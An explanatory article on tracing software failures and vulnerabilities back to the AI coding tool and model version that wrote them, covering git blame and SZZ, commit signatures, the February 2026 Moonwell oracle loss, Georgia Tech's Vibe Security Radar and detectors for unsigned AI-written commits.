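# Tracing software failures to the AI model version that wrote the code

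## What tracing a failure to a model involves

Tracing a software failure to an AI model means working backwards from the failure to the language model that wrote the faulty code, the version of that model, and the instructions and files it was working from. Engineers have long traced faults to the change that introduced them and the person who made it. Models complicate the job because they now write a good deal of the code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports that, by April 2026, the AI tools that sign their work were making over 320,000 changes a month in public repositories. Unlike a human programmer, one model version also writes code for thousands of unrelated customers at once, so a weakness in it may recur wherever those customers used it.

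### From a request to a running program

Model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train language models and offer them to others. Software teams use these models to write programs, which they then release and run. The teams mostly use the models through coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write, run and change code over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot, from the code-hosting company GitHub.

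The work begins with a request in ordinary language, such as to fix a bug in the login page. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what follows as a loop in which the agent searches the project's files, makes an edit, runs the tests, reads the results and repeats until the task is complete. The model alone can only produce text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, supplies the tools, permissions, settings and standing instructions. The context is everything the model was given when it wrote the code, including the request, the earlier conversation, the files the agent opened and the output of commands it ran.

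When the edit works, the agent or its user saves it as a commit, a recorded change to the repository that holds the project's code and history. Each commit includes an author, a time and a short message. The agent or user then usually opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. A colleague reviews the proposal, perhaps sends it back for changes, and then merges it. At the next release, the merged code goes into production, meaning the servers or devices that users depend on. Visual Studio Code's *Explore Agentic Development* describes much the same process for Copilot's cloud agent, which takes an assigned task, works on it in an isolated environment and opens a pull request.

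People often rework code after a model writes it. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Claude Code pull requests in which 45.1% of the merged ones underwent further changes. The code that fails in production may therefore be a mixture of the model's work and people's edits.

### Outages, vulnerabilities and CVEs

An outage is a period in which a service stops working or works too badly to use, and people notice it quickly. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) essentially define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to read what should be private (confidentiality), alter what should not change (integrity) or stop what should be running (availability). A vulnerability can sit in a working program for years before anyone finds it, and by then some of the records needed to trace it may no longer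 exist.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities identifiers, called CVE IDs, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a US government guide, compares the list to a dictionary of vulnerabilities in specific code bases. An authorised organisation, often the product's supplier, assigns each ID.

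Three of the programme's rules limit how useful the list is for tracing. Assigners should not give an ID to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available, or treat a fault with no security impact as a vulnerability, so an outage that began with an ordinary bug in a company's private systems will normally have no CVE. Products should also share an ID only if they share the vulnerable code. If a model wrote the same mistake independently in twenty unrelated projects, the list would normally hold twenty entries, and their IDs would not show that they were connected.

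### The chain from failure to context

An investigator has to trace the failure to the faulty lines, the lines to the commit that introduced them, and the commit to the tool, the model version and the context. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

Investigators find the faulty lines by reading error logs and crash reports and by trying to reproduce the failure. If they know of an earlier release that worked, they can also search the code's history. Most teams keep that history in Git, whose "git bisect" command repeatedly picks a commit halfway between the last known good one and the first known bad one for the investigator to test. In an example in Git's guide to debugging, three tests are enough to find the bad commit among about twelve. Neither approach can find a faulty line if none exists. Many vulnerabilities come from a missing check, and some outages come from a conflict between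 two correct pieces of code or from a setting stored outside the code.

The usual tool for tracing lines of code to a commit is "git blame", which shows the last commit to modify each line of a file, with the author and date. In an example from Git's guide, fourteen lines of a Linux file trace to three commits, by three people, from 2005, 2009 and 2014. The last commit to change a line may not have introduced the fault, since it may only have changed the spacing. Lines copied from another file show the commit that copied them, unless the investigator adds an option that makes Git look for the original. Deleted lines do not appear at all, according to Git's manual, even though a deletion can be the fault.

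The best-known automated method for this step, SZZ, starts from the commit that fixed a bug and runs git blame on the lines it changed. Leith (2026) notes in *Between the Commits* that SZZ tends to blame commits that only reformat code or that bundle several changes together. Leith's own study is close to a best case for tracing, because Claude models wrote the entire 21,000-line program, over 210 commits and 25 sessions, and the session transcripts were available. Even there, Git lost the history of code whenever part of a large file moved into a new one. Leith searched for the moved code by its text, and then by the name of the surrounding function, which cut the share of code blocks with no known origin from 11.4% to under 2%.

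The commit may then identify the tool, especially if the tool leaves a signature, a mark in the commit that names it. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that Copilot's cloud agent is listed as the author of its commits, with the person who started the task as co-author, and that each commit message links to the session log. An investigator can quickly find the tool, the person and much of the context from such a commit.

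Tracing is difficult mainly because a signature is easily lost. Claude Code lets users replace the signature with any text, and Cursor, another coding agent, lets them turn it off. Horikawa and colleagues found that Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, had changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. Other tools, which Khosravani and Mockus call "silent", leave no sign of their use in the commit. The code appears under the programmer's own name, and the only trace may be a configuration file elsewhere in the project. A missing signature therefore doesn't prove that a human wrote the code.

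Signatures that name the tool often omit the model version, and people disagree about whether it belongs there. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidelines asked contributors to add a tag naming the agent and model version. In July 2026, kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) proposed replacing both with "LLM", for large language model. Brauner argued that naming the model gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and added little or no useful information. In the first draft of the change, Brauner also doubted the value of any disclosure rule, since most contributors outside the core group did not comply.

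In a November 2025 mailing-list exchange, Sasha Levin, another kernel maintainer, had wanted the version number included so that the project could compare the results it was getting from different models. One contribution mentioned in that exchange was tagged only "Google Gemini", a product name that covers many versions. In a message that Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026) quoted in reply, Theodore Ts'o, also a kernel maintainer, wrote that this would be difficult because some contributors use unreleased models whose names may not be public. Brauner is right that the version is of little use to someone reviewing a single change, but it becomes useful later, when somebody has a reason to suspect one version and wants to find what else it wrote.

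Even a tag that names the exact model version can mislead, because users can switch models partway through a Claude Code session, and one commit may then contain lines from two models.

The last link, to the context, depends on the session transcript. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's own machine. According to Anthropic's guide to the folder where transcripts are stored, they can also hold the harness's standing instructions, the tool definitions and the settings of each request. This is nearly everything an investigator could want, but Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and users can prevent them from being written at all. Deleting or disabling transcripts protects users, because the files are unencrypted and include any password that a command prints. Anthropic suggests a shorter retention period to reduce this exposure,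 but that also removes the evidence for any vulnerability discovered after the deletion. With GitHub Copilot, users can delete sessions they ran on their own computers but not those of the cloud agent.

A surviving transcript may show a warning from the user that the model no longer had when it wrote the faulty line. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early on. Coding agents also do not usually record which test failure or decision led to a given line. *TraceCoder* (2026) tries to fill this gap by storing the repair history of each piece of code. Broader formats for trace records, which link lines of code to a tool, a model and a conversation, are recent.

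### Who wrote it, what caused it and who pays

Suppose an investigator has every link. Three questions remain distinct, and an invented case shows how far apart the answers can be.

An engineer at a company that sells booking software to clinics asks a coding agent to add a page where patients can download their invoices. Two years earlier, a consultant wrote in the project's file of standing instructions that individual pages don't need to check logins because an outer gateway checks them all. The company has since retired the gateway, but the sentence is still in the file. The model writes the page without a login check, a reviewer approves it, and now anyone can read a stranger's invoice by changing the number at the end of the web address.

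Authorship attribution establishes which person, tool or model version wrote the lines. Here it was the model version, which produced the whole page.

Causal attribution means determining whether the failure would have been less likely with another model version or another context. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so a single rerun proves little. The company repeats the request a hundred times with the original model and context, and 94 of the pages lack the check. In the same number of runs, 92 pages lack it with a rival model, and 3 lack it with the original model when the sentence about the gateway is removed. Removing that outdated sentence makes far more difference than changing the model, so the sentence is the cause. If the rival model had left out the check only 5 times in a hundred, the choice of model would also have been a cause. A failure can have more than one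 cause, and which ones the investigator finds depends on the alternatives tested.

Whoever is legally responsible must pay for or repair the harm. In this example, the company's contracts with the clinics make it liable for any leak of patient data, even though the model wrote the page and the consultant wrote the sentence.

Some institutions already distinguish writing code from being responsible for it. The Linux kernel guidelines forbid AI agents from adding the tag that certifies a contributor's right to submit code, and they make the human who submits the code fully responsible for it. Anthropic's *Claude Code* page states that "decisions about what code ships remain with the human." Both positions come from interested parties, and a court may disagree.

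Of the three, causal attribution requires the most from the records. A rerun requires the saved context and a model version that the developer still offers. Analyzing the logs without a rerun is a poor substitute, at least when a program does it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts had marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Another 2025 method, based on causal inference, identified the right step 36.2% of the time.

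### What the answer is for

How far back an investigator needs to trace a failure depends on the purpose of the investigation. Repairing the failure requires the least tracing, and the team seldom needs to know which model wrote the code. It needs the faulty lines, usually the commit, and sometimes the context. If the team fixes the invoice page but leaves the sentence about the gateway in the context, it will soon have another page with the same fault.

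Knowing the model version matters a great deal for finding similar flaws elsewhere. A software team that has found a particular mistake in one version's code will want to inspect everything else that version wrote, and the model developer may want to warn other customers. Both need to trace forward from the model version to every commit that contains its work. Traceability includes this forward search as well as the search from a failed item back to its source. Git blame only traces backwards, and if a signature omits the version, nobody can use it to find that version's other work.

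Deciding who pays for a failure depends on which model version wrote the code and whether that code caused the failure, and then on contracts and law. Of all the uses of tracing, this is also the one where the people who hold the records may have the most to lose by handing them over.

To improve the next model, a developer needs to know how often a version makes a given mistake, in what contexts, and out of how many attempts. Commit histories skew these figures because they omit errors the agent caught before committing. Leith reviewed session transcripts covering 105 occasions when Claude generated code and found that 15 (14.3%) introduced a real error that was corrected before any commit. Most of the errors were in the tests, and four were in the program itself.

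## The Moonwell loss of February 2026: a faulty change that named its model

On 15 February 2026, an update to the cryptocurrency lending service Moonwell caused it to price an asset worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Automated traders immediately exploited the error. The record of the update listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and within two days a security auditor had publicly blamed the model. Many AI-assisted changes have no such credit or omit the model version, so this record was an unusually good starting point for a trace, although it did not show what the model had done.

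### How cbETH came to cost $1.12

Moonwell is a lending protocol, a set of programs on a blockchain that lends some users' deposits to others without a bank. Borrowers must first pledge collateral, which other people can take if it no longer covers the loan. The protocol values the collateral using a price oracle, a program that supplies market prices.

One form of collateral is cbETH, a token that represents ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) set aside to earn rewards. Because the rewards accumulate, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether in February. Its price in dollars takes one multiplication:

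price of cbETH in dollars = ether per cbETH × dollars per ether

A cbETH price of $2,200 implies that ether was trading at about $1,964, since 1.12 × 1,964 is roughly 2,200.

Holders of Moonwell's token, who vote on changes to the protocol, had approved a proposal called MIP-X43. It switched Moonwell's remaining markets to new price contracts from Chainlink, an oracle supplier, which would let Moonwell keep some of the profit that traders make from price updates. The change took effect at 18:01 UTC, and for cbETH it left out the second number in the multiplication. Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, explains that the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate". The protocol therefore treated 1.12 ether as 1.12 dollars. The price was too low by a factor of about 1,964, the missing dollar price of ether.

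### Three ways to count the loss

When collateral falls too far in value, a lending protocol lets anyone liquidate it by repaying part of the borrower's debt and taking collateral of matching value. Bots do most of these liquidations. At Moonwell's false price, a bot that repaid about $1.12 received a token worth $2,200, without having to break into anything.

Rekt's anonymously written *Moonwell*, the fullest public account, puts the amount seized at 1,096.317 cbETH. That was worth about $1,228 at the false price and about $2.41 million at the market price. Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, noticed the problem within four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. Liquidations of existing loans continued because correcting the oracle required a mandatory five days of voting and waiting.

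Besides the value of the seized tokens, the damage can be measured by the protocol's bad debt, which press reports mostly used, or by the borrowers' losses, which Moonwell later calculated. To see how the last two differ, suppose a borrower has pledged 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, for a loan of $10,000. A bot repays $11.20 of the loan and takes all ten tokens. By Moonwell's method, the borrower has lost $21,988.80, the market value of the tokens minus the debt repaid. The borrower still owes $9,988.80 but has no collateral left to recover by paying it. If the borrower doesn't repay, that sum becomes bad debt, a loan the protocol cannot expect to get back.

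Rekt gives the total bad debt as $1,779,044.83 across eleven assets. The largest part, $1,033,393, was owed in cbETH. Much of this probably came from a second group of users, who pledged a little collateral, borrowed cbETH at the false price and kept it. Most of the rest was owed in ether and dollar-linked tokens, which is consistent with ordinary borrowers being left with loans and no collateral.

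The borrowers' losses were larger. According to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026), an article produced partly with AI, 181 borrowers lost a total of about $2.68 million. At Moonwell's reference price of $2,200, that is about 1,218 cbETH, more than the 1,096 in the early reports. The later count is probably higher because it runs to 18 February and includes liquidations that happened while the correction was pending.

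Adding $1.78 million to $2.68 million would count some of the money twice. If the hypothetical borrower never repays the $10,000 loan, the borrower's net loss is $12,000 and the protocol loses $9,988.80. Together, these losses equal the bot's gain of $21,988.80.

### From the price to the co-author line

Moonwell's votes and code are public, so the false price was easy to trace to proposal MIP-X43 and from there to pull request 578, which a core contributor with the username anajuliabit had submitted. A commit message in the pull request contained the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6".

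That line is good evidence that the contributor used this model version on the commit, since nobody has suggested a reason to forge it. But it applies to the whole commit, so it does not show which lines the model wrote.

Rekt attributes four specific edits to Claude. Claude corrected the validation of a type of number, stopped the code from deploying the same oracle twice, removed an unused import and added a check that a price was above zero. None of these is the missing multiplication. The price check and the fault both concern oracle prices, but the wrong price of $1.12 is above zero and would pass the check.

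Going by this list, the model worked near the error and failed to notice it. Rekt goes further and concludes that "the AI made the error". The model may have written the faulty cbETH setting in some other part of the pull request, but the contributor may equally have written it or copied it from an older file. Protos traces the error to the pull request as a whole, and neither account identifies the commit that introduced the setting. Running git blame on the setting would be the obvious next step, although the commit would not show who had chosen the price source.

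The contributor's request to Claude matters as much as who wrote the code. If the contributor told Claude to use the cbETH/ETH feed, the model followed a bad instruction without objecting. If the contributor asked only for a working cbETH price, choosing that feed was the model's mistake. Outsiders have had to guess what the prompt said. *The Moonwell Oracle Exploit*, by ohmygod, calls it "probably correct" and illustrates the point with invented code. A session transcript or a trace record could show what the contributor actually asked for.

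Protos reports that people looking at the contributor's GitHub profile found over 1,000 commits in the previous week, or more than 140 a day. Few people could write that much by hand, so coding agents probably wrote a large share of it, and the contributor can't have had long to read each change. But this evidence is circumstantial, and it doesn't show who wrote one particular setting or whether the contributor edited it afterwards.

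The evidence on review has a similar gap, because it doesn't show whether anyone who approved the change worked out what the new cbETH price would be. GitHub's Copilot examined all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the change, and 99.1% of the votes cast on the proposal were in favour. The reviewers and voters had the opportunity to stop the change, but they and Copilot all missed the error. Most voters were probably relying on the reviewers.

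### Did the model or the missing test cause the loss?

Pashov, an auditor of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), started the public argument on 17 February with a post that ForkLog reproduced. Pashov said that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code" and asked whether this was the first hack of "vibe-coded" Solidity, a language for smart contracts. Vibe coding means accepting a model's code with little or no close reading. As evidence, Pashov cited commits in the project that named Claude as a co-author.

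The co-author line also helped get the case into a public database of AI incidents. The OECD's entry, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, classifies the case as an AI incident partly because an AI system was explicitly named as co-author of the code. If the contributor had switched off the signature, the same failure might have been recorded as an ordinary configuration error. Counts of AI incidents based on such entries will therefore overrepresent teams that disclose their tools.

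Pashov soon moderated the accusation, adding that a person behind the AI decides what to use and reviews it, and that a security auditor may review it too. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, Pashov also accepted that even senior programmers could have made the same mistake, and criticised Moonwell for not testing rigorously enough. The later position fits the evidence better, because the first post wrongly treated a co-author line as proof of who wrote the faulty code.

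Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, a company that makes trading software, criticized the tests in more detail. He argued that an automated test suite should catch this kind of error whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Moonwell had tests, but none checked whether a price was plausible. One cbETH is worth slightly more than one ether, so even a rough rule, such as rejecting any cbETH price below half the price of ether, would have blocked the update. Ohtamaa added that whoever deployed the change should also have checked it by hand.

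This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on who wrote the faulty setting. A required plausibility test before release would have stopped the setting from going live, so the missing test was a cause of the loss in the sense of causal attribution. To show that Claude Opus 4.6 was also a cause in this sense, an investigator would have to rerun the task with other models and the original context.

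Ohtamaa did test Claude, but on an easier task. Ohtamaa asked it to inspect the pull request and find "what oracle address is incorrect". The result would show whether Claude could find a fault it had been told about, but not whether it would have noticed the fault unprompted or had introduced it. The wording does suggest that the fault lay in the address of a price source. A model normally has to find such an address in a file or in the request, which is another reason to want the context.

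Patrick Collins of the security company Cyfrin gave a reason to keep some of the blame on AI, writing that "AI is really good at convincing you that your code is good". Clean, well-commented code with sensible checks may make reviewers less suspicious, which would weaken the review meant to catch the model's errors. This is plausible, and the careful edits that Rekt attributes to Claude might reassure a reader. But there is no testimony from Moonwell's reviewers about why they approved the change or whether they knew a model had worked on it.

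Moonwell's team proposed compensating the borrowers without first establishing who had left out the multiplication. Subject to a vote, Moonwell would pay the whole sum itself, with about $310,000 coming immediately from a treasury and the remaining $2.37 million or so from future revenue over up to 12 months. According to The Cryptonomist, the team reasoned that users had trusted Moonwell with their assets and had done nothing wrong. This reasoning applies regardless of who made the error.

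### The failure of November 2025

Moonwell had lost money to a false price three months earlier. On 4 November 2025, its Chainlink oracle valued one token of wrsETH, another asset based on ether, at about 1.65 million ether. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* gives the value as about $5.8 billion. Within 30 seconds, an attacker began borrowing against tiny amounts of wrsETH, taking far more than the tokens were really worth. The attacker made about $1 million and left Moonwell with $3.7 million of bad debt, twice as much as in February.

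Rekt is wrong to treat the two failures as the same mistake, a missing multiplication by the dollar price of ether. Leaving that out makes a price far too low, as it did in February, but the November price was far too high. Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, blames the November loss on a wrong figure from Chainlink itself. Behnke's company, Halborn, sells security services to projects like Moonwell, so it has an interest in recommending more safeguards, but the direction of the error supports this account.

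Both cases lacked any safeguard against absurd prices. Behnke pointed this out on 11 November, three months before the cbETH failure. A simple upper limit would have stopped the November price but not the February one. A rule that suspended lending and liquidation whenever a price changed a thousandfold between updates would have caught both.

The earlier failure therefore weakens the claim that the model's involvement explains why a single bad price could cost so much. Moonwell was already exposed to bad prices, and the one in November came from an outside supplier rather than from a change to Moonwell's code. The earlier failure also makes the team's omission in February harder to excuse, since they had already had an expensive warning. Moonwell's own contributors prepared the update that lacked the multiplication, but the history of oracle trouble gives almost no evidence of whether a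 person or a model left it out.

Moonwell's history is also not enough to determine whether using the model made pricing failures more likely. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) counts four such failures between October 2025 and August 2026, and only the February one has a publicly reported link to a model. The others had different mechanisms. In October, prices on different exchanges diverged during a market crash, and in August an attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token and borrowed against it. One failure in four is little evidence of the model's error rate without a count of the working changes it helped write.

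## Georgia Tech's tracker of vulnerabilities introduced by AI tools

People found the co-author line at Moonwell because they were already investigating an expensive failure. *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by Georgia Tech's SSLab, searches for such lines systematically. It checks vulnerabilities published since May 2025 for signs that an AI tool wrote the flawed code. By 20 March 2026, the team had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, which are public notices that describe a flaw and the affected versions. These cases are good evidence that AI tools introduce vulnerabilities into released software, but the totals are a poor estimate of how many such vulnerabilities exist and don't show which tool is safest.

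### From an advisory to a verdict

The team does not appear to have published a paper, so the best descriptions of the method are on the tracker's website and in its code repository. The team's software downloads advisories from public databases, including GitHub's and the US National Vulnerability Database. For each advisory, it looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, by following links in the advisory or searching GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's identifier. It then runs git blame on the code that the fix changed, to find the commit that introduced the flaw. If that commit has an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address, a language model judges whether the commit caused the vulnerability. The Vibe Security Radar website lists 40 tools whose signatures the software can recognise.

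The model first reads the fix to identify the vulnerability and the relevant files. It then examines each signed commit and explains whether and how that commit led to the vulnerability. The team drops a case if the model rates every signed commit as unrelated or unlikely to be the cause.

One of the listed cases, CVE-2026-32021, is a vulnerability in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people control through chat apps such as Feishu. An owner can restrict access through Feishu to a list of permitted user IDs. OpenClaw also checked senders' display names against that list. Senders can change their display names, so an attacker could get in by using a permitted ID as a display name.

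The advisory lists 2026.2.22 as the first release with the fix. The fix presumably removed the comparison with display names, and running git blame on the removed lines would identify the commit that last changed them. The tracker lists Claude Code as the tool, which means the software found that tool's signature. It lists GPT-5.4 as the model that confirmed the link. The list does not show which Claude model wrote the comparison or what the programmer had asked for.

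This verdict mainly attributes authorship. The judging model checks that the signed commit introduced the flaw, but nobody reruns the task to see whether another model, or the same model with different instructions, would have avoided it.

The judging model has also changed over time. The website's method page names Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model that the team warns may misjudge borderline cases, while the most recent entries list GPT-5.4. Georgia Tech SSLab's code repository describes a quick screening with about 80% precision, followed by an agent that can make up to 50 tool calls to explore the project's history. Another Vibe Security Radar file explains that a single investigating model replaced a vote among three. None of these documents gives an error rate for the final verdicts.

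### How SZZ chooses a commit

The blame step uses SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It assumes that the lines a fix deletes or changes caused the bug.

*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) tested this on bugs in the Linux kernel, whose programmers often record which commit introduced the bug they are fixing. On average, SZZ found 60% of the responsible commits, and 49% of the commits it flagged were correct.

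The errors occur partly because the fix for a missing check may only add lines, which leaves SZZ with nothing to trace. Another OpenClaw case on the tracker, CVE-2026-31990, is an example. The program did not check whether a file's destination was a link leading outside the folder where the file was supposed to stay. The team's software still linked this case to Claude Code, so it can sometimes overcome the problem.

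Moving code causes errors in tracing who wrote it. If an AI tool reorganises a file that people wrote, git blame may show the tool's signature beside their old mistakes. The tool's signature may also disappear from the trace when a person reorganises a file that the tool wrote.

Even when there is a line to trace, SZZ may stop at the wrong commit. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-SZZ*, give the example of CVE-2018-1322, a flaw in the account-management program Apache Syncope. The program kept a list of private fields that nobody should be able to search by, but the list left out three of them, including users' answers to security questions. An attacker could work out the answers by watching which searches returned results. The fix added the three missing entries to a single line, which three earlier commits had touched:

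1. The oldest created the list without the three entries.
2. The next expanded the list from two fields to five, still without them.
3. The newest removed a different field.

The people who labelled the case by hand chose the oldest commit as the source because the flaw was there from the start. Plain SZZ would stop at the newest commit. V-SZZ, a variant designed for vulnerabilities, goes back one more commit and stops because the line had changed too much to count as the same line. Cao and colleagues' system checks at each step whether the flaw was already present, and reaches the right commit.

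If an AI tool had made the newest commit, plain SZZ would blame the tool for a flaw that was already in the file. The Georgia Tech team's judging model might catch that mistake, because the commit has an AI signature. If an AI tool had instead made the oldest commit and people had made the later ones, plain SZZ would stop at a commit with no AI signature, and the case would normally drop out before reaching the judging model. The checks after the blame step can therefore remove false attributions but do little to recover missed cases.

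Newer methods are better. Risse and Böhme built an agent that turns the fix into short search terms and looks for them in the history of the affected files. It scored 0.81 on the Linux bugs, compared with 0.54 for SZZ. The score combines the two percentages above and has a maximum of 1. Vulnerabilities seem to be harder to trace. Cao and colleagues' best scores were 0.74 on a set of flaws in C and C++ programs, and 0.59 and 0.38 on two sets from Java programs.

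### The count and what it misses

The tracker found about 18 cases from 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists 6 new cases for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. These figures add up to the 74 cases confirmed by 20 March, so the March figure probably covers less than three weeks. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* classes 14 of the 74 as critical and 25 as high severity. The latest public count seems to be 78, on the tracker's home page, which covers advisories up to 24 March.

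More people were using coding agents, and more of them were building whole projects with little review, so the rise does not prove that AI-written code was getting worse. A single project can also have a large effect on the count. Five of the ten most recent cases on the 24 March list were in OpenClaw, which, according to Securelist, had more than 200 CVEs registered in the second quarter of 2026.

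Later totals will also depend on how hard people look for flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs published by notable organisations in June and around 2,500 in July. The June count was more than three times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. If AI-written flaws are among those that people are now finding, the tracker's count will rise even if the tools write the same code as before.

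The team describes its total as a lower bound. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it had scanned by 24 March came with a fix, so the software could not trace the other 35,600 or so. For the same reason, it mostly cannot trace vulnerabilities in closed-source programs. Even when the software can trace a case, it still needs a signature.

The tracker can miss cases when an AI tool's signature has been removed from a project. Researcher Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be heavily vibe-coded. Its developers had removed most traces of AI tools, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Based on projects like this, Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700 cases.

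That estimate is an educated guess. OpenClaw is unusual in how much it relies on AI and how thoroughly its developers removed the traces, and nobody knows how many of its other 280 or so flaws a model wrote. Still, Zhao is probably right that the total is too low, because it would be too high only if the flaws wrongly attributed to AI outnumbered the ones the tracker missed.

Zhao also warned against treating the low total as a sign that AI writes safe code. Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI tools had caused only 74 of about 50,000 vulnerabilities, Zhao argued, their code would be "orders of magnitude safer" than code written by people, which the team does not find credible. Zhao attributed the low total to "detection blind spots".

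The warning is sound, but the gap is smaller than it looks. If about 24% of the 43,849 advisories had a fix and could therefore be traced, 4% of those would be about 420 cases, less than six times the number found. Undetected AI code explains only part of the gap. Many of the flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026 probably predate coding agents, and much of the new AI-written code is probably in small projects that nobody examines closely enough to file an advisory.

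### Why the counts cannot rank the tools

Of the 35 cases from March, the team attributed 27 to Claude Code, 4 to GitHub Copilot, 2 to Devin and 1 each to Aether and Cursor. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code's count is the highest largely because it "always leaves a signature", though it does so only under its default settings. Copilot's inline suggestions, which complete code as a person types, leave no trace.

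OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is an extreme example. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its signature up to late 2025, although another census had counted 814,522 pull requests from Codex by July of that year. Claude Code showed the reverse pattern, with 850,157 commits and 5,137 pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus explain that projects usually accept Codex's work through a squash merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and erases the signature. The Georgia Tech software tries to recover the original commits from GitHub, but that helps only if they were signed. It attributed none of the March cases to Codex, but that is weak evidence that Codex wrote no vulnerable code.

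Signatures can also point to the wrong author. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI traces in security fixes, cautions that commit details are self-declared and that a tool's name may match a person's. Claude and Devin, for example, are also first names. The tracker uses email addresses and co-author lines, which should prevent most of these mix-ups, so this is a much smaller problem than missing signatures.

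The counts also lack a denominator, the amount of code each tool wrote. An invented example shows how a safer tool can end up with the higher count:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 lines | 1 | 3 |
| Vulnerabilities introduced | 100 | 60 |
| Share of code with a signature | 90% | 10% |
| Vulnerabilities a tracker can attribute | 90 | 6 |

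Tool B's code is three times as likely to contain a vulnerability, but the tracker lists 15 times as many for Tool A. Dividing each tool's attributed cases by all the lines it wrote still puts the tools in the wrong order, with 0.9 per 100,000 lines for Tool A and 0.3 for Tool B. Dividing by signed lines only, 9,000,000 for Tool A and 200,000 for Tool B, gives the true rates of 1 and 3 per 100,000, but only if signed and unsigned code are equally risky and people examine both tools' code equally closely. With uncorrected counts, the maker of Tool A could improve its position in the table by turning off the signature.

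The tracker's total cannot measure risk because it has no denominator, but some people already use it that way. *VibeGuard* (2026), which proposes a security check for AI-generated code, cites the 74 cases among findings that have "quantified the security cost" of such code.

Researchers can calculate a rate when they know who wrote each commit. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, used an automated checker to scan each project for insecure patterns before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 apparent vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written only by people and 0.15 for those that people and agents wrote together. Many of the checker's warnings may be harmless, and the vibe-coded projects may have been riskier to begin with. Still, the low rate for joint work suggests that how people use an agent matters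 a great deal.

Khosravani and Mockus also had a denominator, and their result points the other way. When a person fixed a bug, the previous commit to the same file was Claude Code's only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. However, their measure covers all kinds of bugs and leaves out those that agents fixed themselves. That omission could be large, because 55.4% of Claude Code's commit messages mentioned fixing something. The two studies do not settle whether agents write safer code than people, and neither ranks the models.

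The tracker can't be used to rank models either, because it lists tools, not models. "Claude Code" covers every Claude model used with it, and Cursor lets users choose among models from several companies, so a flaw listed under Cursor may come from a Claude or GPT model. Some signatures include the model version, as Moonwell's did, and the team could publish it in those cases. That would help defenders, since Zhao notes in *Bad Vibes* that models tend to repeat their mistakes, and an attacker who finds one flaw can scan thousands of repositories for the same pattern.

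## Identifying AI-written code when no label was left

The Georgia Tech tracker can count a flaw only if the commit behind it has an AI tool's signature. Without one, an investigator has to judge from the commit's message and code. Horikawa and colleagues tested this approach on millions of commits and found that it works better than chance but not well enough to settle who wrote a particular commit. About two-thirds of the commits that their best detector flagged as AI-written were counted as human-written in the study.

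### A test with the signatures removed

To test a detector, researchers need commits whose authors they know. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories and used signatures to pick out those by five coding agents: Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. They left out Codex because their rules could not identify its commits. After excluding automated accounts, they counted commits with no recognised AI signature as human.

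The researchers then removed text that would give away the answer. They deleted lines that credited a tool, linked to its website or came from its standard templates, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained the detectors on one group of repositories and tested them on another, so the detectors could not succeed by memorising a project's habits.

A detector scores each commit by how likely an agent is to have written it. The usual measure of a detector is its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best detector, which based its scores on the words in the commit message and the code, reached 0.859.

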